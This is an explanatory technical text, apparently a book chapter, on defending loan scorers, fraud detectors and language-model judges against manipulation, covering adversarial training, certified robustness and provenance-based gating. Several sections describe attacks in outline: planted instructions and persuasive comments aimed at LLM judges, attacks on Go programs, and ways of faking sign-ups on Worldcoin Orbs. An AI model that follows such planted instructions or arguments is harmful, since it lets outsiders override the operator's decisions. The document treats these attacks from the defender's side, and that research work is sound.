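Niewzwaag and colleagues tested adversarial training on their Lending Club scorers, using 80% ordinary loans and 20% attacked ones. The attacks changed only the six fields an applicant could plausibly manipulate. FGSM and PGD moved values toward approval by up to a tenth of the field's range. DeepFool looked for the smallest change that would flip the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise set some values to their minimum or maximum at random, which looks more like bad data than fraud. One version of the training used all four attacks.

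The table shows the share of bad loans that the transformer caught. It leaves out PGD because the results were almost identical to those for FGSM.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With salt-and-pepper | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| Mixed | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

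Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not protect the model from FGSM or DeepFool. The model had learned to handle only random extreme values, and an applicant who wants a loan doesn't make random changes. Mixed training did best overall and reduced performance on unaltered loans by less than one percentage point.

But the 94.4% is suspiciously high, because the model caught more bad loans when they had been manipulated than when they hadn't. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift as a sign of a bad loan. A real applicant could avoid detection by changing the fields in a different way.

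Another problem is that the attacks used to test the hardened logistic regression were almost certainly built against a different model, probably the one trained only on ordinary loans. After FGSM training, the logistic regression caught 71% of unaltered bad loans and 87% of manipulated ones. An FGSM attack built against a logistic regression lowers the risk score of every bad loan it changes, so it can't increase the share caught. If the attacks were built against a different model, the table shows how well hardened models resist old attacks, and an applicant who practised on the hardened model could do much better. A fair test requires rebuilding the attack against each hardened model.

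Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. Each test set had about 3,900 loans, compared with 62,600 before. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random good loan as safer than a random bad one, where guessing scores 0.5. The neural network scored 0.698 without an attack, 0.588 under FGSM and 0.545 under DeepFool. Mixed training raised the scores under attack to 0.761 and 0.759, again higher than without any attack. Salt-and-pepper training left the FGSM score at 0.589. The same types of training therefore helped against the same attacks as on Lending Club. The transformer, which had gained the most on Lending Club, gained much less on Prosper, so an operator can't rely on one lender's results to choose a model type.

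### A smaller gain, and a doubtful estimate of losses

Baviskar created new attacks during training, as in the step above, and found a much smaller benefit. On the same ranking measure, adversarial training raised a neural network's score under PGD from 0.658 to 0.666. It also raised the score without an attack from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack still lowered the score by 0.077. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03. This matters to a lender that uses those predictions to set interest rates.

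Baviskar also estimated the effect of the attack on a loan book, in notional units.

| Measure | No attack | PGD attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 | +5.1% |
| Loss exceeded in only 5% of scenarios | 37,376 | 38,141 | +2.0% |
| Average loss in those worst 5% | 53,814 | 54,192 | +0.7% |

Expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed, summed over all loans. The probability appears to be the model's own prediction. If so, the estimate rises when an attack makes good customers look risky and falls when a bad borrower hides her risk, even though the lender then loses more. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to what fraud would cost.

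Counting bad loans approved gives a better estimate. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them would default, and each default costs $4,000. The transformer trained on ordinary loans misses 24.1% of the bad loans without an attack and 49.5% under the DeepFool attack. If every applicant who would default used the attack, the lender would approve 508 more bad loans and lose about $2 million more.

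### Decision trees

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so adversarial examples for training them have to come from attacks that only query the model. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack examples equal to a quarter of the training data. Their XGBoost phishing detector's average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy on unattacked inputs fell by only 0.001. But a random forest trained on the same data became less accurate under attack, falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that the training attacks were too large for a model that was already fairly robust.

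Another approach changes how training picks each tree's splits. A split tests one field against a threshold, and ordinary training picks the split that best separates good cases from bad ones. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker can move any case within ε of a threshold to either side of it. Its method scores each possible split by the worst outcome the attacker could cause, then picks the split with the best score. In the paper's ten-case illustration, one split classifies eight cases correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every decision wrong. A split on another field classifies only seven correctly, but the attacker cannot lower that number.

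*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, a faster method with a setting that trades accuracy for ordinary users against robustness to attackers. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared GROOT with several alternatives in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. These are their results on a sample of 10,000 online payments.

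| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

An exact solver checked whether any allowed change could flip each decision, so the figures don't depend on how good an attack was. But the allowed changes were tiny, at most 0.00015 per input. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen this size so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its correct decisions, but the one they tested lost most of them, so the result may depend heavily on how they tuned it. On German credit data, where changes could be as large as 0.06, the ordinary forest fell only from 73% to 70%, so GROOT had little to fix. Robust trees look like an easy way to fix thresholds that sit too close to real cases, but the payment test gives no reason to think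 they would stop a fraudster who switches to another type of card.

### Weighting changes by their cost

Training with the same ε for every field assumes that an attacker can change every field equally easily. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead have the developer rate how much it costs an attacker to raise each field and, separately, to lower it. A spammer, for example, can buy a new domain name for less than it costs to rent a new server. The tree is then trained to allow for larger changes in fields that cost less to change. On Twitter spam, the best model made evasion 10.6 times as costly as ordinary training did. Allowing for larger changes generally reduced accuracy without always making the model more robust, so the developer still has to test several settings.

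Kireev and colleagues also take account of what the attacker stands to gain. They give each case its own budget,

ε(x) = g(x) − τ,

where g(x) is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit the attacker would accept. A borrower seeking $500,000 will spend more on deception than one seeking $5,000, so the model should resist larger changes on the bigger loan. On home loans, training with one budget for everybody barely hindered profit-seeking attackers, and one setting even increased their profit. Training with separate budgets cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy, even when it ignored attacks worth less than $1 million. It also helped against attackers with a fixed budget. This suits lenders well, since they know the size of each loan even if they know little about who might attack.

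### Teaching a language model which text to obey

For a language-model judge, the closest equivalent is to train the model to treat a submission as material to assess, not as instructions. StruQ, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2024, puts the operator's instructions and the submitted data in separate parts of the prompt. Software removes the reserved markers from the data so that a submission can't imitate the operator's part. The developer then trains the model on examples that include some with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct response ignores that instruction. SecAlign, a later method, uses pairs of responses, one that follows the operator and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. In their developers' tests, both methods stopped most simple injections, and SecAlign stopped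 more of the optimised ones.

This training works because the right response is easy to define as whatever the model would have said without the planted instruction. The right response to an argument is harder to define. When the marketplace seller writes that 9 late orders out of 60 do not amount to "repeatedly", her letter contains no instructions. A model that treats the letter purely as data will still weigh her argument, and it should, because the appeal would otherwise be pointless.

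A developer could also try adversarial training on arguments, by searching for comments that add no facts but flip a correct verdict, then updating the model to resist them. This training needs cases with known answers, so someone must first decide what a term such as "repeatedly" means. It also needs examples in which an argument rightly changes the verdict, because a model trained only on misleading arguments could learn to ignore every argument.

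### Whether more capable models are harder to fool

Training a model against known attacks may not protect it from new ones, as research on the game of Go shows. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. In 2024 a follow-up project found that adversarial training protected Go programs against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

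Language models show a similar gap between ability and robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and co-authors, found in 2025 that larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless developers also trained them to resist attacks. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to learn this resistance. However, when developers doubled the computation they used for adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs.

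OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that many attacks on the company's o1 models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, even without adversarial training. The benefit was weaker when the rule was ambiguous, as the marketplace's rule is because of the word "repeatedly".

The 2026 tests of language-model judges fit this pattern. In Subramanian's tests, the leading models resisted the note about a verified answer far better than a small model, but fake citations still swayed them. In Li and colleagues' phishing test, forged records worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on the open-weight GLM models. Stronger models seem better at recognising an obvious trick, but not reliably better at judging whether a plausible claim should be believed. Operators who upgrade to a stronger judge therefore need to rerun the attack tests.

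## Proving a limit on what an attacker can change

Adversarial training protects a model against the attacks its developer thought to run. Certified robustness is stronger, because it is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter a decision. If A(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker could submit in place of x, the operator has to prove that

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in A(x).

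Known attacks give a lower bound on the share of decisions an attacker can change, and proofs give an upper bound. If the best known attack flips 20% of a lender's correct decisions, and a verifier (a program that looks for proofs) proves that 70% cannot be flipped, it is unknown whether an attacker could flip the other 10%.

### A certificate for the toy lender

The toy lender from earlier approves anyone whose score z is at least 0. Suppose an applicant can move her utilisation by 0.05, her number of accounts by 1 and her income by $2,000. Multiplying each change by the model's weight for that input, with income in units of $10,000, gives the most that z can move:

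3.0 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.71.

The lender can therefore certify any decision whose score is more than 0.71 from the threshold, without running any attacks. It can't certify the decision for the applicant at −0.4, because making all three changes would raise her score to 0.31 and get her the loan.

The lender can certify more decisions by limiting what applicants can change. If it gets income figures from employers and counts only accounts more than a year old, applicants can change only their utilisation. Then z can change by at most 0.15, so the lender can also certify the refusal at −0.4.

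### Bounds for neural networks

In the toy model each input has a fixed effect, so the largest effects add up, but in a neural network the effect of one input depends on the others. The simplest way to handle this is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single number.

Take a network with one standardised input t and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, t), h₂ = max(0, 2t), z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3.

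An applicant with t = 0 scores −0.3 and is refused, but she can move t anywhere between −1 and 1. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The interval method combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ and gets an upper bound of 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it can't rule out an approval. But no applicant can reach that score, because h₁ is 1 only when t is 1, and h₂ is 0 only when t is 0 or less. The interval method ignores that the two neurons share an input, and in a deep network such errors can build up from layer to layer.

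Linear bounds do better because they keep t in the calculation. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (t + 1)/2 and h₂ is never below 0.5t, so

z ≤ (t + 1)/2 − 0.5t − 0.3 = 0.2.

This bound is closer to 0 but still above it. The bound on h₂ could have used a slope other than 0.5. A slope of 0 would give 0.7 again, and a slope of 2 would give 1.7, so good verifiers search for the slope that gives the tightest bound.

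Splitting the problem into two cases settles the question. When t is 0 or less, both neurons output 0 and z is −0.3. When t is above 0, z is t − 2t − 0.3, which is below −0.3. So the applicant can't get approved by changing t, and the lender can certify the refusal. Branch and bound automates this splitting. It computes bounds and, if they are too loose, splits on a neuron that could be on or off, repeating until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Integer programming also works here, as it does for tree ensembles, with a yes-or-no variable for each such neuron.

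Both methods are exact if they finish, but 50 undecided neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Using bounds alone is much faster, but the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the bounds can be too loose to prove that a safe decision is safe.

### Exact answers for decision trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify. The verifier follows every path that a changed row could take and checks the output at the end of each. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

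Proving a limit is harder for an ensemble of trees because the trees share inputs. Suppose a lender adds the scores from two trees and approves applicants whose total is 0 or more. The first tree adds 0.5 for loans under $5,500 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The second adds 0.4 for loans of at least $5,800 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. An applicant who asks for $6,000 scores −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 and is refused, but is willing to change the amount by up to $800.

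| Loan amount | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,200 to $5,499 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| $5,500 to $5,799 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| $5,800 to $6,800 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The refusal is safe, even though taking the best result from each tree separately gives 0.9, an approval. Getting all of those results at once would require a loan that is both under $5,500 and at least $5,800, which is impossible.

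With hundreds of trees and many fields, there are too many combinations of end points to list. Chen, Zhang and their co-authors treat each end point of a tree as a box containing all the rows that reach it. If every two boxes in a group overlap, some row lies in all of them, so the verifier only has to check pairs. It then searches for the overlapping set of boxes, one per tree, with the best total for the attacker. To save time, it can solve small groups of trees exactly and add up the results, which gives a safe but cautious bound. Merging the groups then tightens that bound. On ten datasets, this method was hundreds of times faster than the integer programming used in earlier work, and it gave tight bounds for ensembles of hundreds of deep trees.

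Verification is still slow in the worst case. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete even if every tree makes only one test. It proposes training ensembles that are easy to verify by keeping different trees' thresholds for the same field far apart, so that an attacker can't change the output of several trees with one small change to that field.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) used a logic solver that returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. It found that a model's confidence in a decision was a poor guide to the decision's robustness. A lender that uses boosted trees therefore has to check each case, whereas the toy lender could certify every score far enough from its threshold. Models with shallower trees also tended to be more robust at similar accuracy, so reducing tree depth is an easy first improvement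 for an operator to try.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools each year in the VNN-COMP competition. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for each wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points. It combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, and uses integer programming on smaller networks. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

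In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks, which had time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per case.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
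| Detecting malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

What a verifier can prove depends on more than the network's size. The tool settled every case for VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but some of those cases allowed a change to only one pixel. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, partly because their attention layers contain operations that are difficult to bound. The organisers of several benchmarks removed the easiest cases, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary inputs a verifier could settle.

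Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right and that a verifier can prove safe. One benchmark in the competition used networks that their developer had trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network was right on 83.5% of images and certifiably right on 66.0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2% and certifiably right on 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

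The outlook is better for loan scorers and fraud detectors. These models often have a few dozen inputs and are no bigger than the networks that verifiers handled easily, so an operator can probably get exact answers for many cases. Describing what applicants can change is harder, because a verifier that ignores the links between fields will report counterexamples that no applicant could submit.

Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, but it gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark left out most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs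 that another program can check. Until then, an operator who relies on a certificate should get it from two independent tools.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, randomised smoothing doesn't need to look inside the network, and it works on networks of any size. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer as the decision.

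Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the input to change that majority. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least p_A, and the runner-up has probability at most p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

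can alter the decision. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose a lender uses noise of 0.5 on standardised inputs and the model refuses at least 90% of an applicant's noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The lender would still refuse the applicant if she changed one input by just under 0.64 standard deviations, or four inputs by just under 0.32 each.

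The proof is based on the model that would be easiest to fool among those that refuse 90% of the copies, which is one with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. Moving the input a distance d lowers that model's share of refusals to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). At a distance of 0.5 the share is 61%, still a majority, and at 0.64 it reaches 50%. For any other model that refuses 90% of the copies, the attacker must move the input at least 0.64 to lower the share to 50%.

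The lender can't measure the 90% exactly, so it tests a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower estimate. If it accepts a 0.1% chance that this estimate is too high, then even 100 copies that all get the same answer show only that the true share is at least 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Larger samples take more computing time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. At a 0.1% error rate, a lender issuing a million certificates could expect up to 1,000 false ones. If the sample is too evenly split, the standard procedure gives no answer, so an AI enforcer that uses it needs somewhere to send those cases.

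Noise also makes the decisions less accurate. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. Drawing a moustache that darkens 1,000 values by 100 steps each would be a change of about 12. The certificates are therefore much too small to guarantee that a child can't fool an age check with makeup.

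Adding equal noise to every field in tabular data poorly matches what applicants can do, since some fields are far easier to change than others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that allow larger changes in some inputs than in others. Categorical fields such as loan purpose need a different kind of noise, because adding 0.3 to a category is meaningless.

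Another approach is to train a network with a limit on how steeply its output can change anywhere. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, this can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it suits fewer kinds of network and often guarantees robustness only against smaller changes.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the changes in its stated set. Take an applicant to the toy lender who owes $6,000 on a $10,000 limit, has three accounts and earns $25,000. Her score is −0.8, and the changes above can move it by at most 0.71, so the lender can certify her refusal against them. She opens an unused card with a $3,000 limit, as in the earlier example, which raises her score by 0.815 and gets her the loan. The proof was correct, but the lender had assumed that utilisation could move by only 0.05, and the card lowered it by 0.14.

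False records are a bigger problem, because the operator computes the certificate from the row it receives. If the same applicant falsely claims an income of $44,000, her score is 0.72 and the lender approves her. No change in the stated set would bring the score below 0, so the lender's verifier certifies the approval, but the certificate doesn't show whether the income is real. Cullen and colleagues point out more generally that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, and that an input someone has already manipulated can have a certificate too.

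A certified decision can still be wrong. A model that refuses everybody can have every refusal certified against any change to the input. If a model wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the certificate means only that small corrections to her file won't change the decision. Operators should therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of decisions that are both correct and certified, instead of the share that are certified.

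The set can also be too large. If the toy lender required certificates for income changes of $20,000, its model would have to ignore most of the information that income gives about ability to repay. The set should contain changes that ought to make no difference, such as rounding a balance differently, and changes that are easy to make and that the operator can't detect. The operator has to deal with all other changes by checking the facts.

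Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who sees one learns where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry more that operators who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other security measures.

### Guarantees for language models

With text, the operator can't easily specify which changes shouldn't affect the decision. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. A verifier needs the set of changes to be defined numerically, so researchers usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or sentences.

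One VNN-COMP benchmark, for example, tests sentence classifiers on two safety-related tasks, including recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers made variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. They turned the variants into embeddings of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in 418 of the 1,080 boxes (39%). It found counterexamples in all the others, although the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks.

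Some of those counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces, and a paraphrase that nobody thought to generate could fall outside its box. The proofs also cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

The furthest anyone has got with a complete language model is GPT-2, from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified outputs of the 124-million-parameter version against an attacker who can slightly change every number in the embeddings. The changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word or piece of a word, so the guarantee doesn't cover swapping even one word. Part of the calculation also relies on sampling with a safety factor of two, so it isn't a strict proof. On the 355-million-parameter version, the method certified 41% of its checks and took about 45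 minutes per sample. Qwen3.5-4B, a small judge by 2026 standards, is more than ten times the size of that version.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) considers edits closer to real ones. It studies models that read text of any length with a memory of fixed size. In one of its attacks, each word can be replaced with any of up to eight near-synonyms. If every word in a 300-word letter has eight, a single proof covers all 9³⁰⁰ possible versions. On one task, small models trained for the purpose could still be certified however many times a block of earlier text was repeated, and they were over 80% accurate on unaltered text. But the proofs assume exact arithmetic, and a deployed network rounds its numbers. They also cover only replaced words, not an added sentence with a new argument.

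Other guarantees are narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a small program and used a solver to check it on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives statistical guarantees that a model will answer altered versions of a question correctly, up to a stated failure rate. Such guarantees help with typing errors but are weak against an attacker who can keep trying.

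One certificate for yes-or-no verdicts protects against poisoned training data rather than manipulated cases. The operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each altered training example can affect only one model, and moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Altering k examples therefore cannot change the verdict if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. With 50 models and a vote of 31 to 19, an attacker who alters five examples can narrow the vote only to 26 to 24. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that free text is harder to certify because changing one word alters the probabilities of every word after it.

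None of this would let the marketplace certify its decision on the seller's appeal. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current guarantees mostly cover single components, such as the part that processes images, and that certifying how a whole model follows instructions remains difficult. Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough, because the marketplace would also have to define the set of all letters that argue without adding facts. Even the two people who audited the attack on Jev hardly agreed on which comments changed the right answer. For now, an operator can get a firmer guarantee by keeping untrusted text out of the decision entirely.

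## Designing the system so that untrusted input cannot decide

The marketplace can limit what a seller is able to write in her appeal and choose which parts of it reach the model.

### Giving the judged party less to write

Suppose the marketplace replaces the letter with a form. The seller picks one of six reasons, such as a courier delay or a mistake in the record, and ticks the late orders it applies to. With nine late orders, the form allows 6 × 2⁹ = 3,072 appeals, and the marketplace can run the model on all of them. At the price given earlier for Jev and 2,000 tokens per run, that costs about 26 cents. These runs cover every input the seller could submit, so the marketplace can check whether only the appeals that ought to succeed change the verdict.

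The form has no box for a reason its designer didn't think of, such as a flooded warehouse. A free-text box would solve this, but the marketplace should then send its contents to a person instead of the model. Sellers can also get text into the record through fields that nobody thinks of as text, such as the shop's name, if the record includes it.

### Checking where the data came from

A form limits what the seller can claim but doesn't show whether the claim is true. When she ticks "courier delay", the marketplace can get the delivery record directly from the courier, just as a lender can get income figures from an applicant's employer.

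If the data has to pass through the judged party's hands, a digital signature can protect it from tampering. For example, an employer can use a private key to compute a signature from a payslip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one digit of the payslip makes the signature invalid. A valid signature shows who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is true, so an employer could still sign an inflated payslip for a friend.

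World, formerly Worldcoin, uses signatures to enforce a limit of one account per person. People look into the Orb, a device that photographs their irises and turns the image into a numeric code. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a chapter of the project's white paper, a security chip in the device signs each code to show that it came from a real Orb rather than an attacker's laptop. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that the maker pairs this chip with the Orb's processor during manufacturing.

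The signature matters because without it, an attacker could get an extra account by making up a code that differs from every code already registered. They wouldn't have to impersonate anyone.

With signatures, the attacker has to fool or break into a real Orb, or get a false key accepted as an Orb's. A signature doesn't show that the eye in front of the camera was real. Tools for Humanity, which develops the Orb, lists thermal, infrared and 3D sensors for detecting fraud, so a fake would have to pass all of them. WorldDAO concedes that no hardware of this kind can be perfectly secure. The licence-plate experiment described earlier suggests that forcing attackers to use physical objects weakens an attack but doesn't stop it.

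Breaking into a device could be much more profitable than fooling its sensors. According to the abstract of *Hacking the Orb*, a 2023 Chaos Computer Club talk, someone who gets inside one Orb can generate fake sign-ups and later collect cryptocurrency for them. The attacker would bear the cost of developing the attack once and could use it many times.

Outsiders can test for such attacks only in limited ways. The April 2026 rules of Tools for Humanity's bug bounty cover two Orb models but require flaws to be exploitable remotely. They also forbid tampering with Orbs in the field and require the company's permission for attempts to extract a signing key. These rules are sensible for a live system, but they leave the public with little independent evidence about physical attacks.

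People can also sell genuine accounts. If someone enrolls at a real Orb and then hands the account to a buyer, every signature is still valid. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* describes reports of iris scans on sale for less than $30. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud involving its IDs.

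An operator that relies on World also has to choose a level of checking. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three: a selfie, a government ID or an Orb scan. An operator that accepts selfies gets none of the protection that the Orb's hardware provides.

### Letting the model find facts and code apply the rule

The marketplace can take the verdict away from the model by writing its rule as a formula. Let L be the number of late orders, E the number that the courier confirms were its own fault, and T the total. Ordinary code closes the account if

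(L − E) / T > 0.10.

The seller has 9 late orders out of 60, or 15%, so the account stays closed. If the courier confirms two delays, the share falls to 11.7%, which is still too high. If the courier confirms three, the share is exactly 10%, and the code reopens the account.

The model may still be useful for finding E, for example if the courier sends its explanations as emails. The seller could then try to make the model report three excused delays when there were none. To prevent this, the code should accept an excused delay only if the model gives an order number and the courier's own system shows a delay for that order.

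Some systems that settle prediction markets already divide the work similarly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a bot built for UMA, a service that settles bets. The bot sends questions with clear data to code that queries a database and sends open-ended ones to a language model with web search. It then compares the answer with the current market price.

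That last step brings back untrusted input, because traders can move the price. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* describes a failed attempt to do this in September 2024. Someone spent about $7 million trying to push down the price of a US election bet in order to win $1.5 million on a second bet that depended on that price.

Splitting the work this way is harder when nobody can state the rule exactly. A marketplace can count late orders, but it can't write a formula for whether a product description is misleading. For that kind of rule, the model has to judge, and the operator has to control which text the model sees.

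### The Provenance Gate

Provenance is the record of who supplied each part of an input. Wang and colleagues use it in a defence called the Provenance Gate, which they designed to stop attacks like their own, in which outside comments argue for a wrong decision without adding facts. The operator first decides which sources may change the facts of a case. For the marketplace, these might be its own records and the courier, but not the seller or her rivals. The gate then works as follows:

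1. Run the model on the record and the authorised entries, leaving out all other text.
2. Use the resulting decision, whatever the model decides when it sees everything.
3. If the model's answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions, send the case to a person.
4. If an authorised entry has changed the decision, check that it changed the facts and not the rule. A second question in the same query covers this, and unless the model gives at least a 50% probability that the rule is unchanged, the case goes to a person.
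5. If the full text would have led to a different decision, hold that change and report it.

A simpler gate would run the model without the outside text only when that text had changed the decision. Wang and colleagues point out that this gate would miss comments that cancel a legitimate change. For example, if the courier confirms several delays while a rival argues against the seller, the rival's comment could cancel the effect of the courier's evidence. The decision would then stay the same, and the gate would not run the model again.

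| Text the model sees | Decision |
|---|---|
| Record | Closed |
| Record and courier's entry | Reopened |
| Record, courier's entry and rival's comment | Closed |

The decision is "closed" both before and after the new entries, so the simpler gate would detect no change, but the Provenance Gate reopens the account.

Outside text can't affect the result. Let s be the record, A the authorised entries, U all other text and q the question. The gate's output depends only on the model's answers to (s, q) and (s + A, q). U appears in neither input, so replacing it with any other text leaves the output unchanged. Unlike the certificates in the previous section, this guarantee covers every possible letter and works with a model of any size. It limits who can influence the decision, but the gate will still return a wrong decision if the model misreads the record.

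The proof assumes that every label is correct. An attacker who can get unlabelled text into the record defeats the gate, and the *JevOut* attack inserted its sentences this way. Text could also lose its label by accident, if an employee pastes the seller's letter into a staff note or a language model summarises it for the file. The operator has to label text when it arrives and keep the label on every copy and summary.

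Wang and colleagues also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Jev comes close, but 1.4% of its decisions changed when it received the same cases again with nothing added. This noise doesn't give the seller's words any influence, but if the marketplace reruns the model for every new letter, she can keep writing until a random change favours her. The marketplace can avoid this by storing the decision and rerunning the model only when the record or an authorised entry changes.

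Wang and colleagues replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, and the gate blocked all of them. It held the change in 74 cases and sent the other to a person because the original score lay on a boundary. It also blocked all 225 successful attacks on the five other models. Defences that relied on Jev to discount the comments blocked only 41–57% of the attacks on Jev. The gate's 100% block rate follows from the proof, so the replay mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

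The proof doesn't cover whether legitimate changes still get through. In a small test with 18 records, every authorised change of fact took effect on Jev. On the smallest model, the gate held or escalated 45.5% of such changes, because the model often misclassified a new fact as a new rule. The gate adds at most one query, or none if there are no authorised entries.

### What the gate holds back

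If the seller points out that the marketplace counted one order twice, the gate holds her correction along with the misleading arguments, so an authorised reviewer has to sort through them.

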